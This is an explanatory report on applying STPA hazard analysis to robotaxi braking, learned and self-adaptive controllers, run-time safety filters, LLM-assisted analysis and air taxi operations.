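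"Given" also covers a command of the wrong size or direction, such as braking too weakly, or braking the left wheels harder than the right so that the car swerves. The last way applies only to commands with a duration. If the designers instead use one command to start braking and another to stop, releasing the brakes too soon counts as a stop command given too early, so the analyst still finds it.

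A well-formed statement has five parts. In the first example, the controller is the driving software, the type of unsafe action is "does not give", the action is the hard-brake command, the context is a pedestrian in the path whom only hard braking can save, and the hazard is H-1. Reversing the statement gives a constraint on the controller. In this example, the software must give the hard-brake command when a pedestrian is in the path and only hard braking can stop the car in time.

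The most common mistakes are in the context, meaning the conditions that make a control action unsafe. "The software brakes too late" has no context, so a programmer cannot implement anything from it. "The software does not brake, resulting in a collision" has an outcome in place of the context. "The software does not brake because it has classified the pedestrian as a parked car" has a cause in place of the context, which stops the analyst from looking for other causes of the same omission. The context must describe the true state of the world, regardless of what the controller's process model contains.

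Analysts also keep an unsafe action on the list when something else should catch it, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which that safeguard fails too. For Uber's car, Leveson and Thomas would keep late braking on the list even though an operator sat ready to take over.

### A context table for hard braking

An analyst who lists contexts without a method will miss some. In his thesis, Thomas splits the context into variables, gives each a few values, and lists every combination. For each combination, the analyst asks whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether not giving it would be.

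Three variables can describe the robotaxi's situation. The first is whether a pedestrian is in its path, so near that only hard braking can stop the car in time. Its value is yes, no or unknown, where unknown means that the sensors have detected something but cannot determine whether it is a person in the path. The second is whether a vehicle is following too closely to stop if the robotaxi brakes hard. The third is whether the robotaxi's speed is low (under 10 mph) or high. Together they give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 contexts, and with two questions for each, 24 cases.

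| | Pedestrian in path | Close vehicle behind | Speed | Hard braking given | Hard braking not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | High | H-2, H-3 | H-1 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Low | H-2 | H-1 |
| 3 | Yes | No | High | H-3 | H-1 |
| 4 | Yes | No | Low | Safe | H-1 |
| 5 | No | Yes | High | H-2, H-3 | Safe |
| 6 | No | Yes | Low | H-2 | Safe |
| 7 | No | No | High | H-3 | Safe |
| 8 | No | No | Low | Safe | Safe |
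| 9 | Unknown | Yes | High | H-2, H-3 | H-1 |
| 10 | Unknown | Yes | Low | H-2 | H-1 |
| 11 | Unknown | No | High | H-3 | H-1 |
| 12 | Unknown | No | Low | Safe | H-1 |

Seventeen of the 24 cases are unsafe. Row 3 marks braking for a pedestrian as hazardous because a passenger without a seat belt could be thrown forward, a risk that needs to be addressed. The table also assumes that a hard stop from under 10 mph will not injure a passenger. Analysts should record this assumption and the reasons for it, since it could be wrong for a frail passenger.

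"Unknown" does not quite fit the rule that a context must be a true state, because a pedestrian either is or is not there. Its rows are best read as combining the other two, so an action is unsafe under "unknown" if it would be unsafe with a pedestrian or without one. These rows are useful because the designers must choose what the software does when it cannot tell. Uber's designers chose to treat an unknown object as standing still.

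In six rows (1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11), the car is in danger whether or not it brakes. Thomas suggests first trying to design such conflicts away and, if that fails, deciding which action is least hazardous. For example, if the car is limited to 10 mph until every passenger has fastened a seat belt, and slows down when one comes undone, H-3 can be removed from the table. This resolves the conflict in rows 3 and 11, where the car should then brake.

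The other four conflicts involve a vehicle close behind. If a pedestrian is definitely in the path, the car should brake, because the pedestrian has no protection and the occupants of the vehicle behind usually have some. Designers can make these conflicts rarer by having the car leave more room ahead whenever another vehicle is following closely.

Rows 9 and 10 are harder. Software that brakes hard at every doubtful object will eventually cause a rear-end collision by braking for something harmless, such as a plastic bag. Uber's engineers held back braking for a second to avoid such false alarms. It would be better to brake gently during that second. At 40 mph the car covers about 18 metres each second and needs about 23 more to stop at 7 m/s². If the software waits one second and then brakes hard, the car travels about 41 metres in all. If it slows at 3 m/s² during that second, which most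 following drivers can match, the total is about 32 metres. The constraint would require the software to start braking gently as soon as it cannot rule out a person in the path, and to brake hard if the doubt remains when only hard braking would avoid a collision.

The right policy still depends on how often a doubtful object turns out to be a person. The table doesn't include that frequency, so engineers would need to get it from recorded drives.

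Thomas met the same kind of conflict in a larger case, a valve that closes off the steam line of a nuclear reactor's steam generator. Four variables with two values each gave him 16 contexts. In seven of them, closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, he reported that earlier safety analyses might never have examined those seven for this valve. He provisionally chose to keep the valve open in one of them and closed in the other six. Existing controllers took no account of whether other cooling systems were working, and might close the valve after any rupture. Thomas left the final decision to specialists, so his analysis raises questions about the reactor but does not prove a flaw in it.

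The table is incomplete if it leaves out a relevant variable. Thomas finds the variables by asking what each hazard depends on, then what those factors depend on. H-1 depends on the distance to whatever is ahead and on the car's stopping distance, which depends on speed, road surface, tyres and brakes. The table above omits the last three. Adding whether the road is wet or dry would double it to 24 contexts, and ten variables with two values each would produce 1,024, so Thomas proposes rules and software for filling in large tables. Timing also needs its own columns. In the reactor study, he added one for closing the valve too early and one for closing it too late.

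### From one unsafe action to its causes

In the fourth step, the analyst works out how an unsafe action could happen. In rows 1 to 4, the unsafe action is that the driving software does not give the hard-brake command when a pedestrian is in the car's path and only hard braking can stop the car in time. The analyst asks why the software might not give the command, and why the car might not slow as it should even if the software does give it. Here are four scenarios.

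Road salt has left a film on the lidar's window. The sensor passes its self-test, which checks only its power and signal, but it now detects a person in dark clothing at 45 metres instead of 60. Until the person is within 45 metres, the software's process model shows the lane as clear.

The lidar detects the pedestrian, but the signal is faint, so the software switches between classifying the pedestrian as an "unknown object" and as a "bicycle". At each switch it deletes the earlier positions, as Uber's software did, and predicts that the object will stay out of the lane.

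A car's brakes can respond late even when the software gives the command at the right moment. For example, air in the brake lines delays the pressure by 0.3 seconds, but the software calculates stopping distance as if the brakes were new.

A fleet's managers chose monthly cleaning and yearly brake checks when the cars ran only in a warm, dry city. The company has since sent cars to a city that salts its roads in winter. The managers receive daily figures for cars out of service but no measurements of sensor range or brake delay, so nothing prompts them to change the maintenance intervals.

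The last scenario contains its own unsafe control action. Fleet managers keep using the dry-weather maintenance interval after the cars start driving on salted roads, which leads to H-1. This statement has the same five parts as those about the software, and the control action is unsafe because it is "applied too long".

Each of the three technical faults is harmless alone. Suppose the car is travelling at 40 mph, and the software needs one second after detecting a person to order hard braking. Losing the earlier positions delays the order by another half second.

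| Condition of the car | Distance at which it detects the person | Distance it needs to stop | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 60 m | 41 m | 19 m |
| Dirty sensor only | 45 m | 41 m | 4 m |
| Discarded history only | 60 m | 50 m | 10 m |
| Late brakes only | 60 m | 46 m | 14 m |
| All three | 45 m | 55 m | −10 m |

With all three faults the car hits the pedestrian at about 26 mph. The engineers responsible for the lidar, the software and the brakes could each correctly conclude that the car would still stop in time if theirs were the only fault. The managers' interval makes the combination more likely, because it lets both the lidar get dirty and the brakes deteriorate. So separate analyses of hardware, software and organisation would probably miss this accident, even if all three were competent.

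Leveson and Thomas warn against listing isolated factors such as "dirty lidar" or "air in brake lines". Considering such factors one at a time amounts to an FMEA, the older method that examines the failure of each part separately. A scenario connects the factors to the unsafe action, and it is unfinished until it explains why the feedback was wrong.

Each scenario then becomes a requirement.

| Scenario | Requirement |
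|---|---|
| Dirty sensor | The car must measure each sensor's actual range as it drives, using fixed objects at known distances, and keep to a speed that this range allows |
| Discarded history | The software must keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and predict its path from them even if it cannot classify the object |
| Late brakes | The software must compare the slowing it ordered with the slowing it got at every stop, and use the measured delay to calculate its stopping distance |
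| Maintenance interval | Managers must base the interval on measured sensor range and brake delay, and review it before cars enter a new area or season |

The managers can meet the last requirement only if the engineers meet the first and third, which produce the measurements. A consultant reviewing only the maintenance department could recommend better data, but might not know that the car can collect it.

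Every requirement traces back through a scenario and an unsafe action to a hazard and a loss. If the company changes its brake supplier, engineers can look up which requirements assumed the old brakes. Testers can also use the scenarios, for example by driving a car with salt on its lidar window toward a dummy. The assumptions behind the requirements, such as a sensor range of 60 metres, could serve as the leading indicators that Leveson recommends.

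The tracking scenario is easy to write now because it happened in Tempe. A worked example chosen after the crash gives little evidence of whether analysts would have thought of the scenario in 2017. Finding out would take controlled tests of the method.

### The newer way of building scenarios

The 2018 handbook has analysts work backwards from each unsafe action through a long list of possible causes. In a tutorial at MIT, Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, teaches a more structured procedure that he and others have used since about 2016. The analyst first writes a few broad scenarios, one for each place where the control loop can go wrong. Thomas supplies a sentence pattern for each place and each of the four ways of being unsafe, which makes 16 patterns. For a command that the controller does not give, they come out like this:

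| Where the loop goes wrong | The pattern applied to hard braking | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The sensors correctly showed a pedestrian in the path, and the software did not give the command | It discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions |
| Feedback | A pedestrian was in the path, and the sensors did not adequately show it | Salt on the lidar window |
| Control path | The software gave the command, and the brakes did not receive it | Another computer's command took priority |
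| Controlled process | The brakes received the command, and the car did not slow as ordered | Air in the brake lines |

For each row, the analyst asks why it could happen, first supposing that some part has failed and then that none has. The second question reveals design flaws. Thomas's example is the Mars Polar Lander. If the touchdown sensor worked to its specification and still signalled a landing in mid-air, its input must have been vibration strong enough to trigger it. The analyst then asks what besides touchdown could shake the legs, and finds that deploying them during the descent does.

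Analysts add detail only where no general remedy is available. For example, requiring the brakes to confirm every command, with a second route to the brakes if they do not, might deal with the whole control-path row without a list of every way a message can go wrong. This should keep the documents shorter.

The managers' maintenance interval has no row of its own. The analyst finds it only by continuing to ask why there was salt on the window and air in the lines. An analyst who stops at the first physical answer will fill in all four rows without reaching the managers, unless the control structure already includes them and their commands are analyzed in the same way.

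Thomas says that in every application the new procedure found scenarios that earlier work had overlooked, and he lists projects on aircraft, cars, a satellite and nuclear power. He says it takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to perform. The claim of better coverage still needs independent support, because Thomas devised the procedure and the tutorial gives no counts of the scenarios it found.

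### Where one published study drew its boundary

Sharma and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and two automotive technology suppliers, applied STPA to a real driverless car design. They chose emergency braking because it is important to safety and self-contained enough to analyse in the time they had. The system brakes independently of the car's normal brakes when an object is closer than a threshold distance that varies with speed and road conditions.

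Their unsafe control actions closely resemble the ones above. In the first, the system gives no braking command when the car is inside the threshold, and in another it commands too little force. The team first sorted obstacles into stationary and moving ones, until someone pointed out that the wind can roll a dustbin into the road. They then settled on "mobile" for anything able to move. They also treated cyberattack as a cause, reasoning that a forged speed reading endangers people as much as a faulty one. The team used the resulting requirements as a checklist for finding gaps in the existing design, though the paper does not report how many they found.

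The team generated causes by combining four parts of the control loop (sensors, controller, actuator and controlled process) with four information problems (missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed) and four reasons for those problems (forgery, component failure, unmet electrical requirements or a communication failure). This is quick, and they hoped to automate it. But all four reasons are faults or attacks, and none covers software that works exactly as its designers intended. The team did record one cause of that general kind, an incorrectly predicted path that keeps the system from braking, but attributed it to a fault in image processing. They had also begun with twelve scenarios and dropped the detailed ones when the causes began to repeat. The paper gives no way to tell whether the causes repeated because the analysts had covered everything or because a fixed list of reasons kept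 producing the same ones.

Sharma and colleagues excluded the effect of tyre condition on braking, the effect of poor maintenance on sensors, manufacturing defects, and malfunctioning components from their analysis. They also assumed that the braking system would receive predictions of where surrounding objects were going. Of the four scenarios for the invented robotaxi, these assumptions rule out the dirty sensor and the maintenance interval, and probably the air in the brake lines. Discarded history remains only as one possible reason for a wrong prediction.

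The team stated the limits of its analysis openly and counted its assumptions as part of the remaining risk. That is good practice if someone else then takes responsibility for those assumptions. But the people who maintain a company's cars may never read an engineering report on emergency braking, and so would not learn that the braking relies on clean sensors. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary of the analysis around everything the designers can influence. A car's designers can influence its maintenance because they write the service schedule. Each assumption that stays outside the boundary therefore needs a named person responsible for checking that it still holds.

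## Does the analysis still work when the controller is a trained model?

Investigators could explain why Uber's software kept losing track of the pedestrian in Tempe, because engineers had written a rule that discarded her earlier positions. A trained neural network contains no such rule to find. It turns sensor readings into outputs through a long series of calculations that use numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs score well on examples or in simulation. Developers now use such networks for part or all of the driving, so analysts need to know which steps of STPA still work.

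### What the analyst can't read

Much of the method still works when the controller is a trained model. Braking too late for a pedestrian is unsafe whether a person, a program or a neural network gives the command. Finding the cause is harder with a network. The cause usually lies in the controller's process model or in the rule it uses to choose actions. A network may have equivalents of both, but they are spread over its weights in a form that people can't read.

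The requirements are also harder to find, because engineers train a network on labelled pictures instead of writing down what it must recognise, as they can for a program. If none of the pictures shows a person pushing a bicycle, the requirement to recognise one is missing, even though it was not left out of any document.

How much this matters depends on the model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts the steps of STPA to AI systems in general, distinguishes a linear regression, a reinforcement learning agent and a generative language model because they differ in opacity, autonomy and the complexity of their outputs. An analyst can read the few weights of a small regression. With a large network, the analyst has to rely on the people who train it, experiments on its behaviour, or other equipment that limits what it can do.

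### Training as a control loop

The people who build a network still make decisions that anyone can read. They choose the data, the training goal, the tests and the release date. Each choice is a control action that needs feedback on whether it worked.

Analysts have mostly ignored these decisions. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers, selected from 144 search results, that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Twenty-nine of them, including the emergency-braking study by Sharma and colleagues, modelled only the system in operation. All 31 treated the learned component as a single block.

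Qi and colleagues therefore proposed DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. They tried it on an emergency-braking system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in simulation, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts itself to get more reward. The developers' first control action is to write the reward function, the formula that sets those rewards. If they leave out a secondary goal, the trained system can brake wrongly on the road, and the analyst can trace the error back through evaluation and training to the formula.

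*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a highway driving function run by jointly trained networks. It lists 14 representative unsafe control actions, 11 of them in stages before deployment. The table gives one from each stage.

| Stage | Unsafe control action | A possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Engineers leave out scenarios in which traffic weaves where ramps join and leave the highway | They overlooked regional differences in ramp design | Build a library of ramp scenarios from several regions |
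| Data preparation | Processing does not resolve conflicts between sensors at high speed | It always favours one sensor | Keep estimating how reliable each sensor is |
| Training | Training leaves the network poor at detecting small debris | The data contain too few examples | Collect a debris data set with its own labelling standard |
| Verification | The checking program misses conflicting paths in dense traffic | The test library lacks such traffic | Add it, and set criteria for how much the tests must cover |
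| Deployment | The car does not ask the driver to take over when it leaves its permitted conditions | Its monitor reacts poorly to sudden changes | Use a more sensitive monitor that also predicts changes |

Kou and colleagues are right that an STPA confined to operation would have missed most of their list, but Leveson already draws one control structure for developing a system and another for operating it. These extensions mostly do what STAMP has always required, and the survey shows that analysts of learned systems had rarely done this.

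Waymo's release decision shows why the development loop matters. The people who approve releases could learn only after most of the fleet had the new software that cars were driving on past stopped school buses, and by then it was too late to hold the software back.

Some entries in these analyses are weaker than they look. One of DeepSTPA's unsafe control actions, "Wrong hyperparameter setting", has no context, so nobody can check it. Another concerns a layer that scans an image through a small window and loses detail if the window is too large or moves in steps that are too big. This could plausibly cause the system to miss a distant person, but it is not a command. A checkable version would be that engineers release the braking network when its tests included no pedestrian outside a crosswalk, which leads to H-1, the hazard of being too close to stop. Several of DeepSTPA's safety requirements,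 such as more varied training data, are ordinary good practice, and meeting them would not show that the car brakes in time.

The evidence that DeepSTPA does better is a table in which Qi and colleagues rate their own method as comprehensive and standard STPA as partial. They also rate DeepSTPA's cost and difficulty as high, and standard STPA's as low.

### A policy learned by trial and reward

Examining the developers' decisions doesn't show how the finished network behaves. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to test that behavior in policies, the mappings from observations to actions that reinforcement learning produces. It doesn't check every action in every situation, because that would be intractable.

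1. They define losses, hazards and constraints as in ordinary STPA.
2. In place of the usual control structure, they divide the mission into phases. They draw on the order of events, on groups of situations in which the network's internal activity is similar, and on expert judgement.
3. They train the agent on the whole mission, so that it can learn behaviour that spans phases, and then evaluate each phase separately.
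4. They go through the four kinds of unsafe control action for each phase.
5. They disturb the simulation systematically, with sensor noise, delays, lagging motors, wind or fog, and record which conditions make the agent fail.
6. They turn the failures into limits on where the agent may operate and into changes to its reward function and training programme. Then they retrain it and start again from the second step.

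The case study is a simulated delivery drone that flies through a forest, and the published results concern its obstacle avoidance. After 20 million training steps, the agent flew past a single tree 20 times at each wind level.

| Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. They conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 m/s.

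The paper's own hazard list contradicts this conclusion. The first hazard is breaching the minimum separation of 0.25 metres from an obstacle, and the drone did that even in still air with one tree. The runs counted as successes because the drone didn't crash, but STPA is meant to prevent hazards as well as crashes. The sample is also small. Twenty successes in 20 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, and one run in 20 had already failed at 4.5 m/s.

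The most distinctive part of RL-STPA is the return to training, where Senczyszyn and colleagues added stages of 3 million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close. They left the results for later work and have not yet published them. They also acknowledge that they can find which conditions correlate with failures but not why the network fails, that the search may miss rare cases, and that a simulator may not match reality.

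A tester could have increased the wind without a hazard analysis. The analysis helps by connecting each disturbance to a hazard and prompting the tester to consider all four ways an action can be unsafe, but it doesn't reveal disturbances that nobody thought to include.

### Systems that change themselves in operation

A network frozen before release at least stays the same as the one engineers tested, but some systems adjust themselves while running. The hypothetical robotaxi in the previous section became one when, under its requirements, its software had to measure the brakes' delay at every stop and recalculate the stopping distance.

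*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) divides a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which does the work, such as braking, and a managing system, which monitors and changes the managed system. Earlier analyses looked for hazards only in the managed system, but the managing system is complicated software that can also cause them. Diemert and Weber represent the managing system as a set of controllers that monitor, analyse, plan and carry out changes. The controllers use one store of knowledge as their common process model, so one wrong entry can cause errors in all of them.

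They add a step in which the analyst classifies each adaptation by its effect on safety, and the class determines what the analyst has to examine. The robotaxi examples here are invented.

| Type | What the managing system does | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes nothing that affects safety | Dims the cabin lights |
| I | Picks from a fixed set of options, each shown in advance to be safe in all conditions | Picks one of three following distances, all long enough for ice |
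| II | Picks from a fixed set, each safe only in stated conditions, and confirms the conditions first | Shortens the following distance once it has confirmed that the road is dry |
| III | Uses options that nobody could show to be safe in advance | Retrains the braking network on the car |

The analyst then asks the usual questions about the managing system. For example, it could shorten the assumed brake delay after a run of gentle stops, just before a hard one, which leads to H-1. With Types I and II, the analyst has a finite list to check. With Type III, the system assesses each change while running, so the car's safety depends on how good that assessment is. Diemert and Weber applied the method to three systems from the literature and judged it applicable, which is a weaker claim than that they made such a system safe.

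### Cars driven by one model

Conventional driving software has separate programs for perceiving objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. An end-to-end system learns the whole process, from sensor data to driving. Kou and colleagues distinguish modular end-to-end systems, which keep recognisable parts but train them together, from monolithic ones, in which a single network turns sensor data into commands. Their analysis covers only modular systems, because it works by diagramming the control actions and feedback between the parts.

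In a car driven by a single trained network, the analyst can check whether the lidar received a signal from a pedestrian. But if the car then doesn't brake, it is hard to tell whether the network failed to detect her or detected her but predicted that she would stay out of the way. The distinction matters because engineers would respond to a perception failure with more pictures of people, and to a prediction failure with more examples of people crossing.

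*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that the current practice of approving a system module by module will reach its limits in fully autonomous driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that public evidence of safety is mostly benchmark results. Mathematical proof about the large networks involved is far less developed.

Newer systems use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and written or spoken instructions and produce driving actions, sometimes with an explanation in words. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, warns that such models may perceive objects that aren't there or misread traffic, which could cause needless braking or a missed pedestrian. These are the "given" and "not given" cases for the hard-brake command, so the hazards are the same as before but have different causes.

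The passenger's role has changed more, because a passenger who can tell the car to reverse or overtake is another controller in STPA terms, and the car must sometimes refuse. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, examined this for SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator. They used the car industry's standard hazard analysis and risk assessment rather than STPA. They listed nine driving situations, such as changing lanes or reversing, and worked out what a dangerous instruction would lead to in each. They also recorded what should happen after a safe instruction, because a car that refused every instruction would not get passengers to their destination.

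The model's explanations are outputs of the network, and they can be wrong about why the car moved as it did. An analyst should treat them as feedback that needs checking, like a sensor reading, and not as the readable process model that was missing.

### Can a list of unsafe actions change what a network does?

The most serious objection to this work is that developers may be unable to enforce the analysis's findings in a trained network. When an analyst finds that ordinary software brakes too late in some context, a programmer can add a rule that makes it brake earlier. A network has no line of code that can be changed this way. Developers can add examples, alter the reward or train for longer, but each of these may make the unsafe action rarer without ruling it out. On this view, a long list of unsafe control actions is mostly a record of what might go wrong.

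The objection is right about the network, but STPA sets constraints for the whole system, and other parts can enforce them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned flight test that relies on this. A neural network would steer an aircraft into formation behind another, and a separate filter would check every command before it took effect. The filter passes safe commands unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe command.

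The same mathematics can be worked through for a car approaching a stationary object. Let *d* be the distance to the object, *v* the speed and *a* the hardest braking available. The safety margin is the distance left over after a full stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*

The margin must not fall below zero. If the filter acted only at zero, it would always brake at full force, so it also limits how fast the margin may shrink, to *kh* per second, where *k* is a constant that the designers choose. The margin can then shrink quickly while it is large but not at all once it is gone. If *u* is the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes, the margin changes at a rate of −*v* − *vu*/*a*. Rearranging gives the limit that the filter enforces:

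*u* ≤ *a*(*kh*/*v* − 1)

At 18 metres per second (40 mph), with *a* = 7 m/s² and *k* = 0.5 per second, the car may hold its speed at 60 metres from the object. At 40 metres it must brake at 3.7 m/s² or more, and at 23 metres it must brake at the full 7. The network can order whatever it likes, but no weaker braking gets through. (The calculation ignores the time that brakes take to build up force.)

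This works only if the filter has a correct value for *d*. In the planned flight test, the two aircraft could report their positions, but Hobbs and colleagues still list loss of GPS among the causes that could bring them too close together. Pedestrians don't report their positions. If the filter gets its distances from the same network that missed the pedestrian, it will let the car drive on. It needs its own sensors, as Volvo's automatic braking had. Even then, it can act only on what it detects, and its designers must decide how it treats doubtful objects.

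The second defence is a monitor that watches the machine and switches to something else when it passes a limit. Hobbs and colleagues planned one that would turn off the network and hand control to a safety pilot on board if quantities such as speed or angle of attack left a set range. Kou and colleagues propose monitors for the car's motion, its perception and its planned path, with responses that range from asking the driver to take over to switching the system off, but they report no tests. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its last response has to be a manoeuvre it performs itself, and Cruise's automatic pull-over showed that such a manoeuvre needs a separate hazard analysis.

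Developers can also restrict the conditions in which the network operates. Hobbs and colleagues limited their test to daylight, good visibility, planned manoeuvres and airspace clear of other traffic. A robotaxi company can limit speed, area and weather, but it can't control what other road users do. Developers also need a way to detect when a limit is reached. The drone in the RL-STPA study carries lidar, GPS and motion sensors but no wind gauge, so enforcing its wind limit of 4.5 m/s would require a forecast or an estimate.

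These replies answer much of the objection for hazards that engineers can express as a measurable limit, such as distance or speed. For those hazards, engineers can use the analysis to decide which limits to build. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that such safeguards work poorly against behaviour that nobody anticipated. They are also weak where the danger depends on recognising what something is, such as a school bus with its lights flashing. For those cases, developers still depend on training and testing.

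### Language models as analysts

STPA is already slow, and extending it to data, training and monitors makes it slower, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. STPA suits language models because its fixed phrases, such as "not provided" or "stopped too soon", are easy to turn into questions. Partly for this reason, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) used STPA for an early experiment, in which two experienced analysts judged the unsafe control actions and causes that a model listed for a water heater.

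Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They varied how people worked with it, the complexity of the input and the wording of the prompts. Without human intervention, its results were too unreliable. With a carefully designed division of work, they found it might do better than human experts. STPA-specific prompts produced more relevant answers, whereas general advice on prompting made no significant difference. ChatGPT also tended to be more conservative and less comprehensive. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so ChatGPT's error rate then is a poor guide to the error rates of current models.

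In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested their open-source tool on real analyses by engineers and researchers and report high accuracy. This kind of test is a good way to check whether a model can reproduce what people found, but a poor way to check whether it would notice what they missed.

The most developed attempt is the tool that Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues describe in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). They list the usual faults of such tools, including citing safety standards that don't apply or don't exist, writing constraints too vague to test, and keeping no record of which prompt produced which result. Their software creates an empty slot for each of the four kinds of unsafe control action, for every command of every controller. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply,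 so the software doesn't rely on the model to be thorough. Automatic checks then look for vague wording, unverified standards and similar faults. If errors remain, the tool won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason.

With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Tetteh and colleagues also had it analyse its own design, to see whether it would arrive at the 29 safety principles they had written for such tools. A pair of strong models recovered 26 and a weaker pair recovered 15. But the scoring program only searches the text for certain wording, so the score doesn't show that an expert would accept the analysis. In an earlier trial, the tool seemed to cover some principles fully, but that result disappeared when the researchers repeated the trial under controlled settings.

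The slots ensure that the model addresses every kind of unsafe action, but it may still miss some contexts. The hard-brake command would get four slots, while the robotaxi's context table had 17 unsafe cases. One statement can cover several of those cases, but a model that fills the "given" slot with a vehicle close behind may leave out the passenger without a seat belt. An engineer reviewing the result should first check the slots marked as not applicable, because a wrong entry there removes a hazard from the analysis, while an invented hazard only wastes some time.

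## How does the analysis change for drones, surgical robots and factory robots?

When a robotaxi's software cannot handle a situation, the car can usually pull over and wait. Pulling over can itself be dangerous, as it was with Cruise's car, but a car stopped at the kerb with nobody underneath it is about as safe as a car can be. Many other robots have no comparably safe state. The steps of STPA stay the same for them, but the analyst has to ask what happens after the machine stops.

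| Machine | What happens if it simply stops | What a safe response needs |
|---|---|---|
| Car | It stands in the road and may block it | A clear place to pull over |
| Air taxi or drone | It falls if its rotors stop, and drains its battery if it hovers | Enough energy and a free place to land |
| Surgical robot | Its instruments stay inside the patient | A way to withdraw them, and a team that can finish by hand |
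| Factory arm | It may keep pressing on a person it has trapped | A way to move the arm off the person |
| Two-legged humanoid | It falls over if its motors lose power | Time and space to sit or kneel |

In STPA, stopping is a control action like any other, so it can be unsafe, as can other automatic rescues. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, and its designers required that the rescue manoeuvre not harm the pilot or the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues drew on that requirement for one of the hazards in their planned flight test of a neural network.

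### Air taxis and drones

An air taxi is a small electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), commissioned the University of Warwick to analyse one with STPA before any service began there. The results are in the CAA's *STPA-based Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations* and in a paper by the analysts, Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*. The team first modelled helicopter flights from London to the Silverstone motor-racing circuit on the day of the British Grand Prix, because they expect a daily air taxi service to fly about as often. They then analysed air taxis on the same route.

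The controllers are the regulator, local authorities, the air traffic control company NATS, the aerodromes at each end, and the aircraft's operating company, manufacturer and pilot. The analysts drew a separate control structure for each of five phases.

| Phase | Unsafe control actions | High priority |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and approvals | 124 | 53 |
| Preparing the flight and boarding | 47 | 7 |
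| Take-off | 75 | 31 |
| Cruise | 37 | 15 |
| Descent and landing | 34 | 4 |
| Total | 317 | 110 |

The team looked for causes of only the 110 high-priority actions. They found 377 causes and wrote 432 requirements, which they reduced to 124 by removing duplicates and scoring the rest to rank them. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring method. Experts at the CAA judged that existing regulations, policies and procedures did not cover 56 of the 124. Twenty-seven of those 56 also apply to today's helicopters.

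These totals overstate the number of dangers, because the analysts also counted lost business as a loss. For example, one of the 317 actions is the regulator categorising a flight too late for the operator's plans. Some requirements are also too vague to check, such as one that the regulator "shall be properly trained" to review documents.

One of the more specific findings concerns air traffic control. The loss is a death or injury. NATS gives the pilot an onward clearance, which sets the height and route for the next part of the flight, and the unsafe control action is to give a wrong height or route when another aircraft is close. In the analysts' scenario, the other aircraft has left its flight plan, and neither the controllers nor the air taxi's pilot knows. The analysts therefore require a system that detects such deviations and alerts the controllers. According to Elizebeth and colleagues,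 drawing the control loop made the gap obvious, because the controllers received no feedback about deviations. No existing rule covers this requirement, which also applies to helicopters. The researchers wrote that such a system "must" exist, but the CAA's version says only that air traffic services "should" have one.

The analysis also identified dangers that people in the industry already knew about but had not acted on. For instance, while helicopters wait for clearance into the restricted airspace around Silverstone, the only safeguard regulations provide is that pilots watch for each other's aircraft.

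An aircraft's nearest equivalent to pulling over is a hold, in which it waits outside busy airspace until a controller lets it in. Helicopters can stay up for three hours or more, according to the CAA, and current air taxis for less than one hour. The study therefore lists holding an air taxi longer than its energy allows as an unsafe control action by the aerodrome. It also lists ending a hold too soon, because other aircraft may still be in the way.

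Aircraft may run out of energy before they can land even if each one carries the reserve the law requires. Suppose eight air taxis, each able to hover for ten minutes, arrive together at a site where one can land every two minutes. The first lands at once and the sixth after ten minutes, but the last two run out of energy while waiting. The landing site is a backup that many vehicles may need at the same time, like Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

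An excessive hold could come about in several ways. These scenarios are illustrations, not the study's findings.

- **Software.** The aerodrome's scheduling program lands aircraft in order of arrival and takes no account of remaining energy.
- **Hardware.** An ageing battery holds less energy than its gauge shows, so the pilot reports a reserve that the aircraft does not have.
- **Organisation.** The aerodrome's managers still use holding times that they wrote for helicopters.

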